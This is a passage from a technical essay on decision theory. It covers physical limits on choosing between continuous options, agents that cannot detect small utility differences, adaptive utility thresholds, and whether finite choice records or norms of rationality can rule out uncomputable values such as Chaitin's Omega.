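All these automata read symbols. Suppose instead that a lottery is a wheel with a painted sector, and the agent wins A if the wheel stops on the paint. The agent has to measure the sector, whose size can vary continuously, and this creates a limit that extra memory cannot remove.

Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, explains the limit with the old puzzle of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the ass starts at x. If it starts at a bale, it stays there. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, so a small enough change in x makes only a small change in where the ass is after t seconds. As x goes from 0 to 1, the position after t seconds also goes from 0 to 1, and it cannot skip the values in between. So for any t, including times long enough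 for the ass to starve, there is some range of starting points from which it is still between the bales after t seconds.

Lamport's general principle is that nothing can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017) derives a mathematical version of this principle from the continuity of the device that decides. If an agent is offered either B or a spin of the wheel, some sector sizes must leave it undecided after a minute, and some even after an hour.

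A rule such as "take B if you can't decide" doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has to decide whether it can decide, and the same argument applies to that decision. Random noise doesn't help either. Vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but if the ball lands there by chance, the vibrations are as likely to keep it there as to knock it off.

MacIver (2018), in *Physical and Topological Limitations to Rational Choice*, turns continuity into an argument against the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory itself. It concerns an agent that compares any two lotteries p and q and reports "p is better", "q is better" or "indifferent":

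1. A physical agent bases each report on finitely many observations, and every observation has some margin of error.
2. The agent must therefore make the same report for all pairs of lotteries close enough to the pair in front of it.
3. We can change any pair of lotteries gradually into any other pair. By step 2, the report can never switch along the way, so it is the same for every pair.
4. When p and q are the same lottery, the report is "indifferent". The agent is therefore indifferent between all lotteries.

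For example, an agent with a threshold of 0.73 should report indifference between B and a wheel with exactly 73% of its rim painted. It should report a preference if slightly more of the rim is painted, but no measurement with a margin of error can distinguish the two wheels.

The argument fails if the agent never has to compare two equally good lotteries, because the remaining pairs fall into two separate groups. MacIver objects that the agent could not know in advance that it would never face a tie, and that the precision it needs would still grow without limit near the threshold. He adds that the continuity axiom relies on indifference. The version in the first section uses strict preferences instead, but his objection still holds because the axioms imply that every middle outcome has a threshold probability at which the agent is indifferent.

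Step 2 is less secure when the agent reads symbols. The printed fraction 72/100 doesn't change gradually into 73/100, and an agent that reads both correctly can compare them exactly. Lamport makes a similar point about computers, whose memory registers represent 0 and 1 by two separate voltage ranges. A computer doesn't read a register while its voltage is between those ranges, so it can make definite decisions in a fixed time. The difficulty arises when the computer reads an outside signal that may be changing. The wire may then carry 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. MacIver's conclusion therefore holds for agents that have to measure their lotteries, but not for agents that receive the exact probabilities in writing.

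Even where the argument holds, it applies equally to every utility function with at least one strict preference. An agent has the same trouble near a threshold of one third as near a threshold of Ω. Continuity is therefore no reason to think that uncomputable or very finely specified values are harder to implement than simple ones.

It also reduces the agent's payoff only slightly. MacIver suggests replacing the three reports with a probability of choosing p over q that varies continuously. Suppose the agent with a threshold of 0.73 never spins the wheel if at most 72% of its rim is painted, always spins if at least 74% is, and raises the probability steadily in between. It makes mistakes only when the options are almost equally good. Its average loss is greatest when 72.5% or 73.5% of the rim is painted. It then errs a quarter of the time and loses 0.005 with each error, for an average loss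 of 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A random choice like this must still end in a definite action, so Lamport's principle still applies. Suppose the agent draws a random cutoff between 0.72 and 0.74 and spins the wheel if the painted share is larger. If the share is very close to the cutoff, the agent may have to measure for a very long time. But for any given wheel, the chance that the share and the cutoff are within a billionth of each other is at most one in ten million.

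Waiting works in much the same way. Lamport reports that the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halved every nanosecond, fewer than one decision in 10^15 would take longer than 50 nanoseconds. Engineers therefore give circuits a little extra time, enough to make indecision much less likely than other failures.

Delay is harmless only if the options are still available when the agent chooses. A driver at a railway crossing may be able to cross or wait safely, but not hesitate on the track. Lamport considers it an open question whether this kind of indecision has caused real accidents, since investigators would be unlikely to look for it.

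## Preferences of agents that cannot detect small differences

An agent that has to measure its options will miss differences smaller than its margin of error. The effect on its preferences depends on whether it rounds the value of each outcome, notices only differences above a certain size, or makes random errors when it compares options.

### Rounding outcomes and rounding lotteries

Suppose the agent that valued half a million dollars at 0.73 now rounds every outcome's value to the nearest tenth. Half a million is then worth 0.7, so the expected utility of lottery L falls from 0.602 to 0.59. Lottery M is still worth 0.60, so the agent takes M. By the original values, this is a mistake that loses 0.002 in expected utility. But the agent still satisfies every VNM axiom, because the rounded values 0, 0.7 and 1 also form a utility function.

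An agent that instead rounds the expected utilities of whole lotteries can violate independence, though its indifference is still transitive because every lottery gets a single rounded number. Suppose the agent rounds to two decimal places. Lotteries worth 0.604 and 0.606 become 0.60 and 0.61, so it prefers the second. If choosing a lottery gives the agent only an even chance of playing it, and the worst outcome (utility 0) otherwise, the two choices are worth 0.302 and 0.303. Both round to 0.30, so the agent is indifferent, although independence requires it to still prefer the second.

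### Luce's cups of coffee

Indifference is not transitive when the agent compares options directly and misses small differences. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) objected that the standard theory requires people to discriminate perfectly between utilities. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and a row of 401 cups. The first cup has one cube, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which has five cubes, but the drinker prefers the first.

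Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. For any two options, exactly one of x ≻ y, y ≻ x and x ∼ y holds, and every option is indifferent to itself. There are two further conditions:

- If x ≻ y, y ∼ z and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w.
- If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then no option is indifferent to both x and z.

An agent satisfies both conditions if it prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. In the first condition, x's utility exceeds y's by more than the threshold, while z's exceeds y's by at most the threshold, so x has higher utility than z. Since z's utility exceeds w's by more than the threshold, x's does too. In the second, the utilities of x and z differ by more than two thresholds, so no option can be within one threshold of both. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, with finitely many options, every semiorder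 can be represented by a utility function and a fixed threshold.

Economists more often assume that indifference is transitive. Jamison and Lau (1973) point out in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that this assumption implies an almost perfect ability to tell options apart.

### Why independence fails

Suppose an agent notices only differences in expected utility greater than 0.01. It can have half a million dollars for certain, with a utility of 0.73, or a 71.5% chance of a million, with an expected utility of 0.715. The difference is 0.015, so it prefers the half million.

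Now suppose the agent gets the option it chose if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. The two options are now worth 0.365 and 0.3575. The difference has halved to 0.0075, and the agent no longer notices it. Independence requires the agent to keep its preference, because both options give nothing on tails.

If an agent gets the lottery it chose only with probability α, and otherwise gets a third lottery that doesn't depend on its choice, the difference in expected utility between its options is multiplied by α. With a small enough α, any difference falls below the threshold. So every agent with a fixed threshold and at least one strict preference violates independence.

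If we treat the agent as indifferent between options whose difference it can't detect, its preferences are complete. They are also continuous, because a detectable difference stays detectable after a small enough change. Strict preference is still transitive, because two detectable differences in the same direction add up to a larger one.

The agent can restore independence by ignoring what two lotteries have in common. For each outcome, it subtracts the probability that the lotteries share, then scales up what is left of each lottery so that its probabilities sum to 1. In the example, this removes the 1/2 chance of nothing on tails and brings back the original choice, which the agent can make. Mixing the same third lottery into both adds only shared probability, so it no longer affects the comparison.

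With this method, the agent prefers p to q exactly when p has the higher expected utility under every utility function that differs from its own by at most 0.005 on each outcome. So strict preference is still transitive, but indifference isn't. Some decision theorists would call these preferences incomplete, because the agent has no view about pairs that those functions rank differently.

### A sharp threshold still needs exact values

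A perfectly sharp detection threshold doesn't make uncomputable values easier to implement. Suppose an agent values B at Ω and notices only differences greater than 0.001. It prefers B to a chance q of A exactly when q is less than Ω − 0.001. If a program could make all these comparisons, we could use it in a binary search to compute Ω − 0.001, then add 0.001 to get Ω. Since Ω is uncomputable, no program can implement these preferences.

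The agent cannot detect a difference as small as a millionth, but the exact point where its indifference begins depends on every digit of Ω. A program can imitate the agent only if we allow some error in the location of that point.

### How undetected losses add up

Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.01 holds an option x worth 0.500. A trader offers to swap it for y, worth 0.492, and then to swap y for z, worth 0.484. The agent notices no loss in either swap, so it accepts both. The trader then offers to return x in exchange for z and a fee worth 0.005. The agent accepts, because x is better than z by 0.016, and the 0.011 left after the fee is still above the threshold. It now has what it started with, minus the fee. After 100 rounds it has paid fees worth 0.5.

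Even without a fee, a long chain of swaps can do the agent great harm. Fifty swaps that each lose 0.009 add up to a loss of 0.45, although the agent never notices a loss.

These schemes work only if the agent accepts swaps that bring no detectable gain. It can refuse them, since being indifferent doesn't oblige it to trade. But it will then also refuse a series of improvements that are each too small to detect, even if they would add up to a large gain.

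The agent can also remember the best option it has held and compare each offer with that. If it refuses every offer it can detect is worse, its current option can never be more than 0.01 below the remembered one. In the example, the agent accepts y but refuses z. This takes some memory, and the agent has to recall the earlier option accurately.

A cleverer method is to compare both options with a third. Suppose the agent can't distinguish x, worth 0.500, from y, worth 0.492. If it compares each with a lottery worth 0.485, it can tell that x is better than the lottery, by 0.015, but not that y is, because that difference is only 0.007. It can conclude that x is better than y. Luce used indirect comparisons like this to define an underlying ranking in which indifference is transitive. If the threshold is perfectly sharp and there are enough lotteries to try, the agent can detect any difference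 between two options this way, however small.

### Random errors

Real comparisons rarely have a perfectly sharp threshold. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) cites an experiment that Herbert Simon described in 1959, in which people judged which of two weights was heavier. As the difference in weight shrank, the share of correct answers fell toward one half.

In 1959 Luce also proposed a theory of random choice that fits this pattern. In one common form, the probability of choosing the better of two options is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)), where d is the difference in utility and s measures the noise. If s is 0.01, the agent chooses the better option 88% of the time when the difference is 0.02, but only 52.5% of the time when it is 0.001.

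If the agent has only an even chance of getting the option it chooses, a utility difference of 0.02 shrinks to 0.01, and the rate of correct choices falls from 88% to 73%. But the agent always chooses the better option more than half the time. If we say that the agent prefers whatever it chooses more than half the time, its preferences satisfy all the VNM axioms and are represented by the original utility function.

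This agent can also become more accurate by comparing the same options repeatedly, provided its errors are independent. For a difference of 0.001, the majority verdict of about 1,100 comparisons is right 95% of the time.

Even with random errors, an agent can't match Ω by majority choice. Suppose a program that uses coin flips is certain to reach a choice eventually, and that it chooses B more than half the time when q is below Ω and less than half the time when q is above it. By working through more and more sequences of flips, we could calculate its probability of choosing B closely enough to see whether it was above or below one half. We could then compute Ω, which is impossible.

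### Where to put four levels of value

If an agent can assign only a few levels of value, how well it chooses depends on where the boundaries between those levels are. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares the problem to setting the range of a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only if the range suits the voltage. In his model, an agent sees two amounts drawn independently from the same distribution and tries to take the larger. A few thresholds divide the possible amounts into intervals, and the agent perceives only which interval each amount is in. If both are in the same interval, it picks at random.

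The probability of choosing wrongly is half the probability that both amounts are in the same interval. The probability of error is smallest when an amount is equally likely to fall in each interval. With four levels, the three thresholds should therefore be at the quartiles of the distribution, and the agent chooses wrongly one time in eight. With many thresholds, their density should be proportional to f, the probability density of the amounts.

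Robson notes that we would expect evolution to favour the highest expected fitness rather than the fewest errors. Confusing 0.1 with 0.9 is worse than confusing 0.50 with 0.51. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) finds that the best utility function rises steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes greatly reduce fitness. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) gives Netzer's result for large numbers of thresholds as a density proportional to f^(2/3).

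We can see where the power of two thirds comes from by looking at a small region where the thresholds are a distance h apart. The chance that both amounts fall in a given interval is about (fh)², and there are 1/h intervals per unit of length, so the error rate per unit of length is proportional to f²h. The loss from each error is proportional to h, so the loss per unit of length is proportional to f²h².

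Let g = 1/h be the density of thresholds. The error rate is then proportional to f²/g and the loss to f²/g². At the best placement, adding a threshold must help equally everywhere, since otherwise moving one would improve the result. An added threshold reduces errors in proportion to f²/g², so to minimize errors, this quantity must be the same everywhere, which makes g proportional to f. It reduces loss in proportion to f²/g³, so to minimize loss, g must be proportional to f^(2/3).

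The power of two thirds is exact only in the limit of many thresholds. Robson and colleagues show that, for any number of thresholds, each should be at the mean of the amounts between its two neighbours. A single threshold should therefore be at the mean of the whole distribution, whereas putting it at the median minimises errors.

For example, suppose the amounts are between 0 and 1 and small ones are more common, with density f(y) = 2(1 − y). Four levels give these results:

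| Placement | Thresholds | Wrong choices | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| evenly spaced | 0.250, 0.500, 0.750 | 16.4% | 0.0135 |
| fewest errors (density f) | 0.134, 0.293, 0.500 | 12.5% | 0.0094 |
| density f^(2/3) | 0.159, 0.340, 0.565 | 12.8% | 0.0088 |
| smallest loss | 0.157, 0.336, 0.558 | 12.7% | 0.0088 |

The two-thirds rule is almost perfect with as few as four levels. Adapting the levels to the distribution cuts the average loss by about a third compared with even spacing, and either rule gives most of that reduction.

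Rayo and Becker reach a more extreme answer for an agent with a detection threshold. Their agent chooses an action, such as where to look for fruit, and the amount it finds depends partly on luck. Its happiness must lie between 0 and 1, and it can't rank two actions if their expected happiness differs by no more than a small amount ε. The best happiness function is a single step, with happiness 0 below some amount of fruit and 1 above it. As ε shrinks, the step moves to the amount that the best available action yields on average.

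To see why a step helps, suppose one action yields an average of 10 kilograms of fruit and another 9, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rises steadily from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 kilograms, the expected happiness of the two actions differs by 0.05. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilograms, the better action reaches that amount about 60% of the time and the worse one about 40%, so expected happiness differs by about 0.2. An agent that can't detect differences below 0.1 can tell the actions apart only with the step.

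In Robson's model, the utility levels are placed to compare guaranteed amounts. They can work badly for choosing between gambles, because those choices also depend on the size of the gaps between levels. As the number of thresholds grows, the utility of an amount approaches its percentile rank in the distribution. In the example with common small amounts, the median is 0.293, so its rank is 0.5. An even chance of 0 or 1 also has an expected rank of 0.5. An agent that uses these ranks to choose between gambles will therefore take a guaranteed 0.3 over that gamble, which yields 0.5 on average.

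### Values that move with experience

The best thresholds change when the distribution of amounts changes. Robson and colleagues describe a simple way for an agent to adjust them without knowing the distribution. Whenever an amount falls between two thresholds, both move slightly towards each other. Intervals that receive many amounts therefore shrink, and the thresholds settle close to the placement with the fewest errors. Larger steps make the adjustment faster but less precise.

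One simulation started with nine thresholds that had adapted to amounts distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. It then made large amounts much more common by changing the chance of an amount below y from y to y⁵. Half of amounts had been below 0.5, but now only about 3% were. As the thresholds moved, the utility of 0.5 fell almost to the lowest level, while average utility returned to its original level.

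An agent like this has a VNM utility function at each moment, but the function changes over time. This can also make the agent favour worse sequences of rewards. When rewards rise steadily, the thresholds lag behind, so each reward seems better than it would if they had caught up. When rewards fall, each one seems worse. Robson and colleagues show that an agent can therefore get more utility from a rising sequence than from a falling one that gives more reward.

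### Do brains adapt their values?

Some evidence suggests that animals value rewards relative to the alternatives. Robson describes a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, who recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that preferred reward A to B and B to C. When the choice was between B and C, many of these neurons were more active for B. When it was between A and B, they responded to A much as they had to B before, and to B much as they had to C. In a 1949 experiment by David Zeaman, rats whose reward had increased from small to large ran faster than rats that had always received the large one.

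These results show that valuation depends on context, but not that the brain places its levels in the best way. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin tested a related prediction on people in 2022. *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)* (Hertel, Igan and Smith, 2023) describes the design and reanalyses the data. Each of 150 people made 600 choices between a certain payment and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. In 300 of the choices, the prizes ranged from $16 to $24 and the certain payments from $8 to $12. In the other 300, the prizes ranged from $8 to $32 and the certain payments from $4 to $16. Half the participants began with the narrow ranges and half with the wide ones. The same 30 pairs of amounts appeared in both conditions, so the researchers could compare responses to identical choices.

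If people make finer distinctions among amounts they see often, they should respond more strongly in the narrow condition. They did in the first half of the experiment, where an extra dollar of prize money raised the probability of choosing the gamble in the 30 shared pairs by 6.6 percentage points in the narrow condition and 4.9 in the wide one. Over both halves, the difference was only 0.6 points, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The narrow range of prizes was a third as wide, so percentile ranks would rise three times as steeply there. The measured effect is much smaller, though this regression is only a rough guide to how steeply people's values rise.

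Hertel and colleagues dispute the explanation for this effect. If people were gradually learning the distribution, the effect should have grown over time, but they found no evidence that it grew between the 31st choice and the 300th. Once they accounted for the amounts in the previous choice, the difference between the conditions was no longer significant. They conclude that people were reacting to the amounts they had just seen. They compare this to guessing each new number in a series by repeating the last one, which gives guesses that are right on average even though the guesser has learned nothing about the distribution.

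Their criticism is stronger against the claim that people learn the whole distribution than against adaptation in general. Under the rule Robson and colleagues propose, each new amount moves the thresholds, so if the steps are large, the most recent amounts would have the most influence. People could also have adapted within the first 30 choices, in which case later choices would show no trend.

The second experiment is harder to reconcile with adaptation. Frydman and Jin made high amounts more common in one condition and low amounts more common in the other. They reported that people's choices differed between the conditions but didn't test whether people were more sensitive to the amounts they saw more often. Hertel and colleagues reanalyzed the original data and found that people were less sensitive to those amounts. A reanalysis can't show whether a new experiment would give the same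 result.

*On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) applies the same theory to how people perceive probabilities and tests it in a new experiment. If people distort probabilities as the theory predicts, even someone with precise and stable values for outcomes could fail to maximise expected utility.

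## What a finite record of choices can reveal about utility

An observer sees only finitely many of an agent's choices. These can prove that the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. But if they fit some utility function, and all the probabilities in the lotteries are rational numbers, they also fit a utility function whose values are all rational numbers. So the choices alone can't prove that the agent has an uncomputable utility function.

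### Every consistent record fits fractions

A record here is a finite list of an agent's comparisons between pairs of lotteries whose probabilities are all rational numbers. In each comparison, the agent either prefers one lottery or is indifferent between the two. A utility function fits the record if ranking the lotteries by expected utility reproduces every comparison.

If p is better than q, then Σ (p(x) − q(x))u(x) > 0, where the sum runs over the outcomes x. If p and q are equally good, the sum is 0. These conditions are linear, meaning they multiply the unknown utilities only by known numbers.

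We prove the theorem by removing the unknown utilities one at a time. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) uses this method, a version of Fourier-Motzkin elimination, for statements about probabilities. If an equation contains the utility we want to remove, we solve for that utility and substitute the result everywhere else. Otherwise, each inequality that contains it gives it a lower or an upper bound in terms of the other utilities. Some value satisfies all these bounds exactly when every lower bound is below every upper bound, so we replace the inequalities with those comparisons.

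Every step uses only arithmetic with fractions. Once all the utilities have been eliminated, only comparisons between fractions remain, and they are true because some real-valued function fits the record. We can then work backwards and give each utility a fractional value. Either an equation fixes the utility as a fraction, or it can be anything between certain fractions, and we can always choose another fraction in that range.

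For example, let A be worth 1 and C be worth 0, and suppose the record says three things about B and a fourth outcome, E:

- An even chance of B or E is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C.
- B is better than a 70% chance of A.
- E is better than a 29.1% chance of A.

The agent's own values might be √½ for B and 1 − √½ for E. The first statement gives u(E) = 1 − u(B). Substituting this into the third gives u(B) < 0.709, and the second gives u(B) > 0.70. So we can choose 0.705 for B and 0.295 for E.

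The theorem can fail when the observer doesn't know the odds, because the conditions then multiply unknown probabilities by unknown utilities. Suppose the agent thinks rain has probability r. It is indifferent between B and a bet that gives A if it rains and C otherwise, so u(B) = r. It is also indifferent between an even chance of A and a bet that gives B if it rains and C otherwise, so r × u(B) = 1/2. Therefore u(B) must be √½, which is irrational but computable. A finite set of such conditions can't force a utility to be uncomputable. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, a finite set of conditions built from computable numbers by addition and multiplication has a computable solution if it has any real solution.

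### An agent that values B at Ω

An agent that values B at the Ω whose first 64 bits are known takes B over a 0.7874% chance of A, but not over a 0.7875% chance. These two choices also fit an agent that values B at 1/127, or about 0.0078740157.

An observer can test this by offering a choice between B and a 1/127 chance of A. The agent takes B, because Ω is about a millionth higher than 1/127. This rules out 1/127, but 64/8,127 fits all three choices. Another question could rule that out, but infinitely many fractions would still fit.

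The observer also can't prove that the agent's utilities are computable if the record contains only strict preferences. The three choices leave an interval of possible values for B, and almost all the numbers in it are uncomputable. Exact indifference could show that B's utility is computable, since an agent that finds B exactly as good as a 73% chance of A must value B at 0.73. But a single choice can't establish indifference, because an indifferent agent still takes one of the options.

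### How long the fractions have to be

The fractions that fit a record could in principle be too long to store, but linear programming, the study of finding the best solution to a set of linear conditions, gives a limit on how long they need to be.

Suppose the record takes L bits to write. We scale all the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply each condition by a common denominator, D, of its probabilities to make the coefficients whole numbers. We then require the difference in each strict preference to be at least s, and look for the largest possible s. The largest s is above zero because some utility function fits the record.

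The largest s occurs at a corner of the region of allowed values, where enough conditions hold exactly to determine all the unknowns. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants, which are sums of products of the coefficients. After we substitute any utilities that are exactly 0 or 1 at the corner, each statement contributes a factor of at most 2D + 1 to the size of the determinants. Writing down the statement takes at least as many bits as writing down that factor, because the statement includes the probabilities.

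The numerator and denominator of every utility therefore take at most about L bits each. All the utilities share a denominator, so if the record mentions k outcomes, the whole utility function takes at most about (k + 1)L bits. Since k is less than L, this grows no faster than the square of L.

In *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, Halpern and Pucella use a similar bound in a logic for reasoning about expected values. In their setting, the payoffs are known and the probabilities are unknown, but the conditions are still linear.

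For example, if the lotteries are over 12 outcomes with probabilities in thousandths, fixing the best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0 leaves 11 unknowns, which are the other ten utilities and s. Each statement contributes a factor of at most 2,001, so each determinant is at most 2,001^11, or about 2 × 10^36, and fits in 121 bits. The ten numerators and the shared denominator together fit in 1,331 bits, even if the record covers all of the roughly 3.6 × 10^50 pairs of these lotteries.

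Now suppose the agent values B at the fraction with 10^130 patternless digits. If a record of choices ruled out every other value, a program could compute the fraction from the record. Because the digits have no pattern, the record would have to be nearly as long as the fraction, which is too long for any physical memory. Any record that does fit in memory is consistent with a utility function that can be described by the record plus a short program that solves its conditions. This description is only slightly longer than the record, so no record a physical agent could keep requires a value too long to store.

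A short fraction can still have an endless binary expansion. If the agent finds B exactly as good as a 1/3 chance of A, only a utility of 1/3 fits B, and a computer has to store it as a pair of whole numbers. *Dyadic linear programming and extensions* (2023) shows how to find an optimal solution to a linear program in polynomial time using only numbers with finite binary expansions, if such a solution exists. When a consistent record contains only strict preferences, some utility function with values of this form always fits, because every real number has numbers with finite binary expansions arbitrarily close to it.

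### What approximation costs

A utility function that fits past choices can do badly on new ones. If the record shows only that the agent prefers B to an even chance of A, utilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for B both fit. The loss on future choices depends on how close the stored utilities are to the agent's own.

If every normalised utility is correct to within e, each choice loses at most 2e in expected utility. Expected utility is an average, so the calculated value of each lottery is also within e of its true value, and the earlier argument about estimates within 0.005 applies with e in place of 0.005.

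Suppose B is worth 0.7304 and E is worth 0.7296, and the agent stores both to three decimal places, so e is 0.0005. Both values round to 0.730, so the agent may take E and lose 0.0008, just under the limit of 0.001. If the choice matters only when a fair coin lands heads, the expected loss is half as large, because both lotteries give the same outcome on tails and any error in its stored value cancels out.

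An agent that makes 10,000 choices a day for 80 years makes about 292 million choices. If it rounds each utility to the nearest multiple of 2^−40, each choice loses at most 2^−40 in utility. All its choices together lose less than 0.0003, the value of a 0.03% chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst.

The losses don't add up over a chain of swaps. The agent never accepts a lottery with a lower calculated value than the one it has, so after any number of swaps its lottery is at most 2e worse than the original. For the agent with a detection threshold in the previous section, losses could add up to 0.45 over fifty swaps.

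### Endless records and unusual probabilities

If an infinite record shows, for every fraction q, whether an agent prefers B to a chance q of A, only one real number can be the threshold. If that threshold is Ω, any finite part of the record is also consistent with some fraction, although the whole record is not.

Even a single statement can force B to be worth Ω if a lottery's probability is Ω. The device from Kosoy's example, which runs a randomly chosen program, could give the agent A if the program halts and C if it never does. If the agent doesn't care how long A takes to arrive and finds the device exactly as good as B, then B is worth Ω.

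This can't happen when all the probabilities are computable. Richter and Wong note that if a linear system has a real solution, it also has one in any ordered number system that contains its coefficients and allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The computable numbers are such a system, so if a finite record with computable probabilities fits some utility function, it also fits a computable one.

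### Records of a consumer's purchases

Richter and Wong prove a parallel result for consumers. If a consumer buys one bundle when they could have afforded another, economists say the consumer has revealed a preference for the first. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out cycles in these preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x.

Suppose a consumer has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, the consumer buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When the prices are reversed, the consumer buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each bundle would have cost $8 when the consumer bought the other, so the two purchases form a cycle. Buying 4 apples and 3 pears the first time and 3 apples and 4 pears the second time would not form a cycle, because each bundle would have cost $11 when the consumer bought the other.

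Richter and Wong consider a consumer who always spends all their income, where prices, incomes and quantities are computable numbers. They prove that a computable utility function fits a finite set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy the Strong Axiom. This function always assigns higher utility to more of any good, and it assigns a mixture of two different bundles higher utility than the corresponding average of the bundles' utilities. The proof starts from a 1991 result by Rosa Matzkin and Richter that reduces the problem to a finite set of linear conditions, which have a computable solution because the prices and quantities are computable.

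Their theorem also requires the consumer's demand to be computable. With finite data it always is, because a program can contain the whole list of purchases. With infinite data, computable demand that satisfies the Strong Axiom does not guarantee a computable utility function. Richter and Wong show this with a demand function that Leonid Hurwicz and Richter described in 1971. It is computable and satisfies the axiom, and the consumer always spends the whole income. But the consumer reveals a preference for a bundle x over a bundle y, and for y over every bundle in an infinite sequence that approaches x. Any utility function that generates these choices must therefore be discontinuous at x. Computable utility functions are always continuous, so none can generate them.

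The obstacle here is a jump in the utility function, not an uncomputable number like Ω. Some kinds of utility function can still fit despite a jump. Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, proves that a related consistency condition is enough for some utility function to fit a data set, finite or infinite.

Limits on computing time don't restrict what consumer data can look like either. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) proves that if some utility-maximising consumer could have produced a data set, so could one whose utility function an algorithm can maximise quickly. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems about tractable choice, because those concern an agent that must find the best option on every possible menu.

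### No evidence or no fact

The theorem about lotteries implies that no finite record of choices between them could show that an agent values B at Ω. There may still be a fact about whether it does.

One reason to think there is no such fact is that a physical agent makes only finitely many choices. On the behaviourist reading, its utilities only summarise those choices, and a fraction can do that as well as Ω. An observer could also describe the agent's values by the whole set of utility functions that fit its choices, without picking one. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, take a similar approach to judging how goods are shared out. They test whether an allocation is efficient under some utilities that fit people's past choices, using a ranking that leaves some options uncompared.

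If an agent gives B an ordinary value, such as 0.73, and its finite record contains only strict preferences, the record also fits a slightly different value. So anyone who concludes that there is no fact about whether an agent values B at Ω, because another number fits equally well, should conclude the same about 0.73.

The argument that there is a fact about the agent's exact utility rests on what the agent would choose if asked. Running a program for a finite time can't show that it never halts, yet it either halts or it doesn't. Similarly, an agent with a program for π/4 would make a definite choice between B and any rational probability of A, given enough time and memory. An observer can also prove from the program that the threshold is π/4, which no finite record of these choices could show.

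This defence is weaker for Ω, because no program makes the right choice for every fraction. At most, the observer might find that the agent stores the sentence "B is worth Ω" and uses it to guide its estimates. That would support the claim only on the naive view that utilities come before preferences.

For some agents, the missing digits don't exist yet. If the agent with the endless notebook builds its threshold from the flips of a genuinely random coin, even a complete description of the agent wouldn't determine the digits that depend on future flips.

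## Whether rationality should rule out unimplementable utility functions

No program can make every choice that a utility of Ω calls for. The fault might lie with the agent, the value, or a theory of rationality that permits the value. Most of the relevant arguments come from debates about probability and belief, so it isn't obvious that they hold for values.

### Any number can be a value

The simplest position is that rationality puts no limit on the numbers:

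1. Preferences over lotteries are rational if they satisfy the VNM axioms.
2. Whatever real numbers an agent assigns to finitely many outcomes, ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.
3. So an agent that values B at Ω can be as rational as one that values B at one half.

Premise 2 is part of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) prove formally in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. Premise 1 is open to dispute. Lopez-Wild describes two views of where expected utility theory gets its authority. Some philosophers treat the theory as fundamental. David Lewis, for example, thought that decision theory only spells out platitudes about belief, desire and choice. Others derive the theory's authority from its axioms, which seem rational in themselves.

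On either view, a limit on which numbers a utility function may use would need a separate argument. Transitivity is appealing because of how preferences fit together, whether the threshold for B is one half or Ω. A trader could not exploit an agent whose threshold is exactly Ω, because the agent would never accept a series of swaps that lowered its expected utility.

Critics of completeness object that requiring a preference between every two lotteries is too demanding. A short program can compare any two lotteries for an agent that values B at one half, but no program can do this for an agent that values B at Ω. A defender can reply that the axioms describe coherent preferences and don't require the agent to be able to compute them. Inconsistent beliefs are likewise a fault, even though no program can tell, for every finite set of statements, whether the set is consistent.

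No finite record of choices could show that an agent had violated a ban on uncomputable values, because any such record that fits a utility function also fits one whose values are all rational numbers. Violations of the continuity axiom are undetectable too. Suppose an agent cares about health and uses money only to break ties. Any finite list of its choices between lotteries also fits an agent that values health enormously, but not infinitely, more than money. So anyone who accepts continuity as a requirement of rationality can't dismiss the ban just because violations are undetectable. The ban still needs a positive reason, and the obvious candidate is that no agent can act on uncomputable values.

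### Norms that no agent can meet

That reason relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. A norm applies to an agent only if the agent can meet it.
2. No finite agent can match a utility of Ω exactly.
3. So no norm requires a finite agent to match Ω exactly.

This conclusion removes an obligation to match Ω, but it doesn't forbid an agent from valuing B at Ω.

We could derive a ban from the norm that an agent must match Ω exactly if it values B at Ω, since a finite agent can meet this norm only by not valuing B at Ω. But similar reasoning would forbid many respectable aims. For example, a mathematician can reasonably want to believe all the truths of arithmetic and none of the falsehoods, even though no program can list all the truths without also listing falsehoods. A more plausible norm would require an agent that values B at Ω to choose as well as it can.

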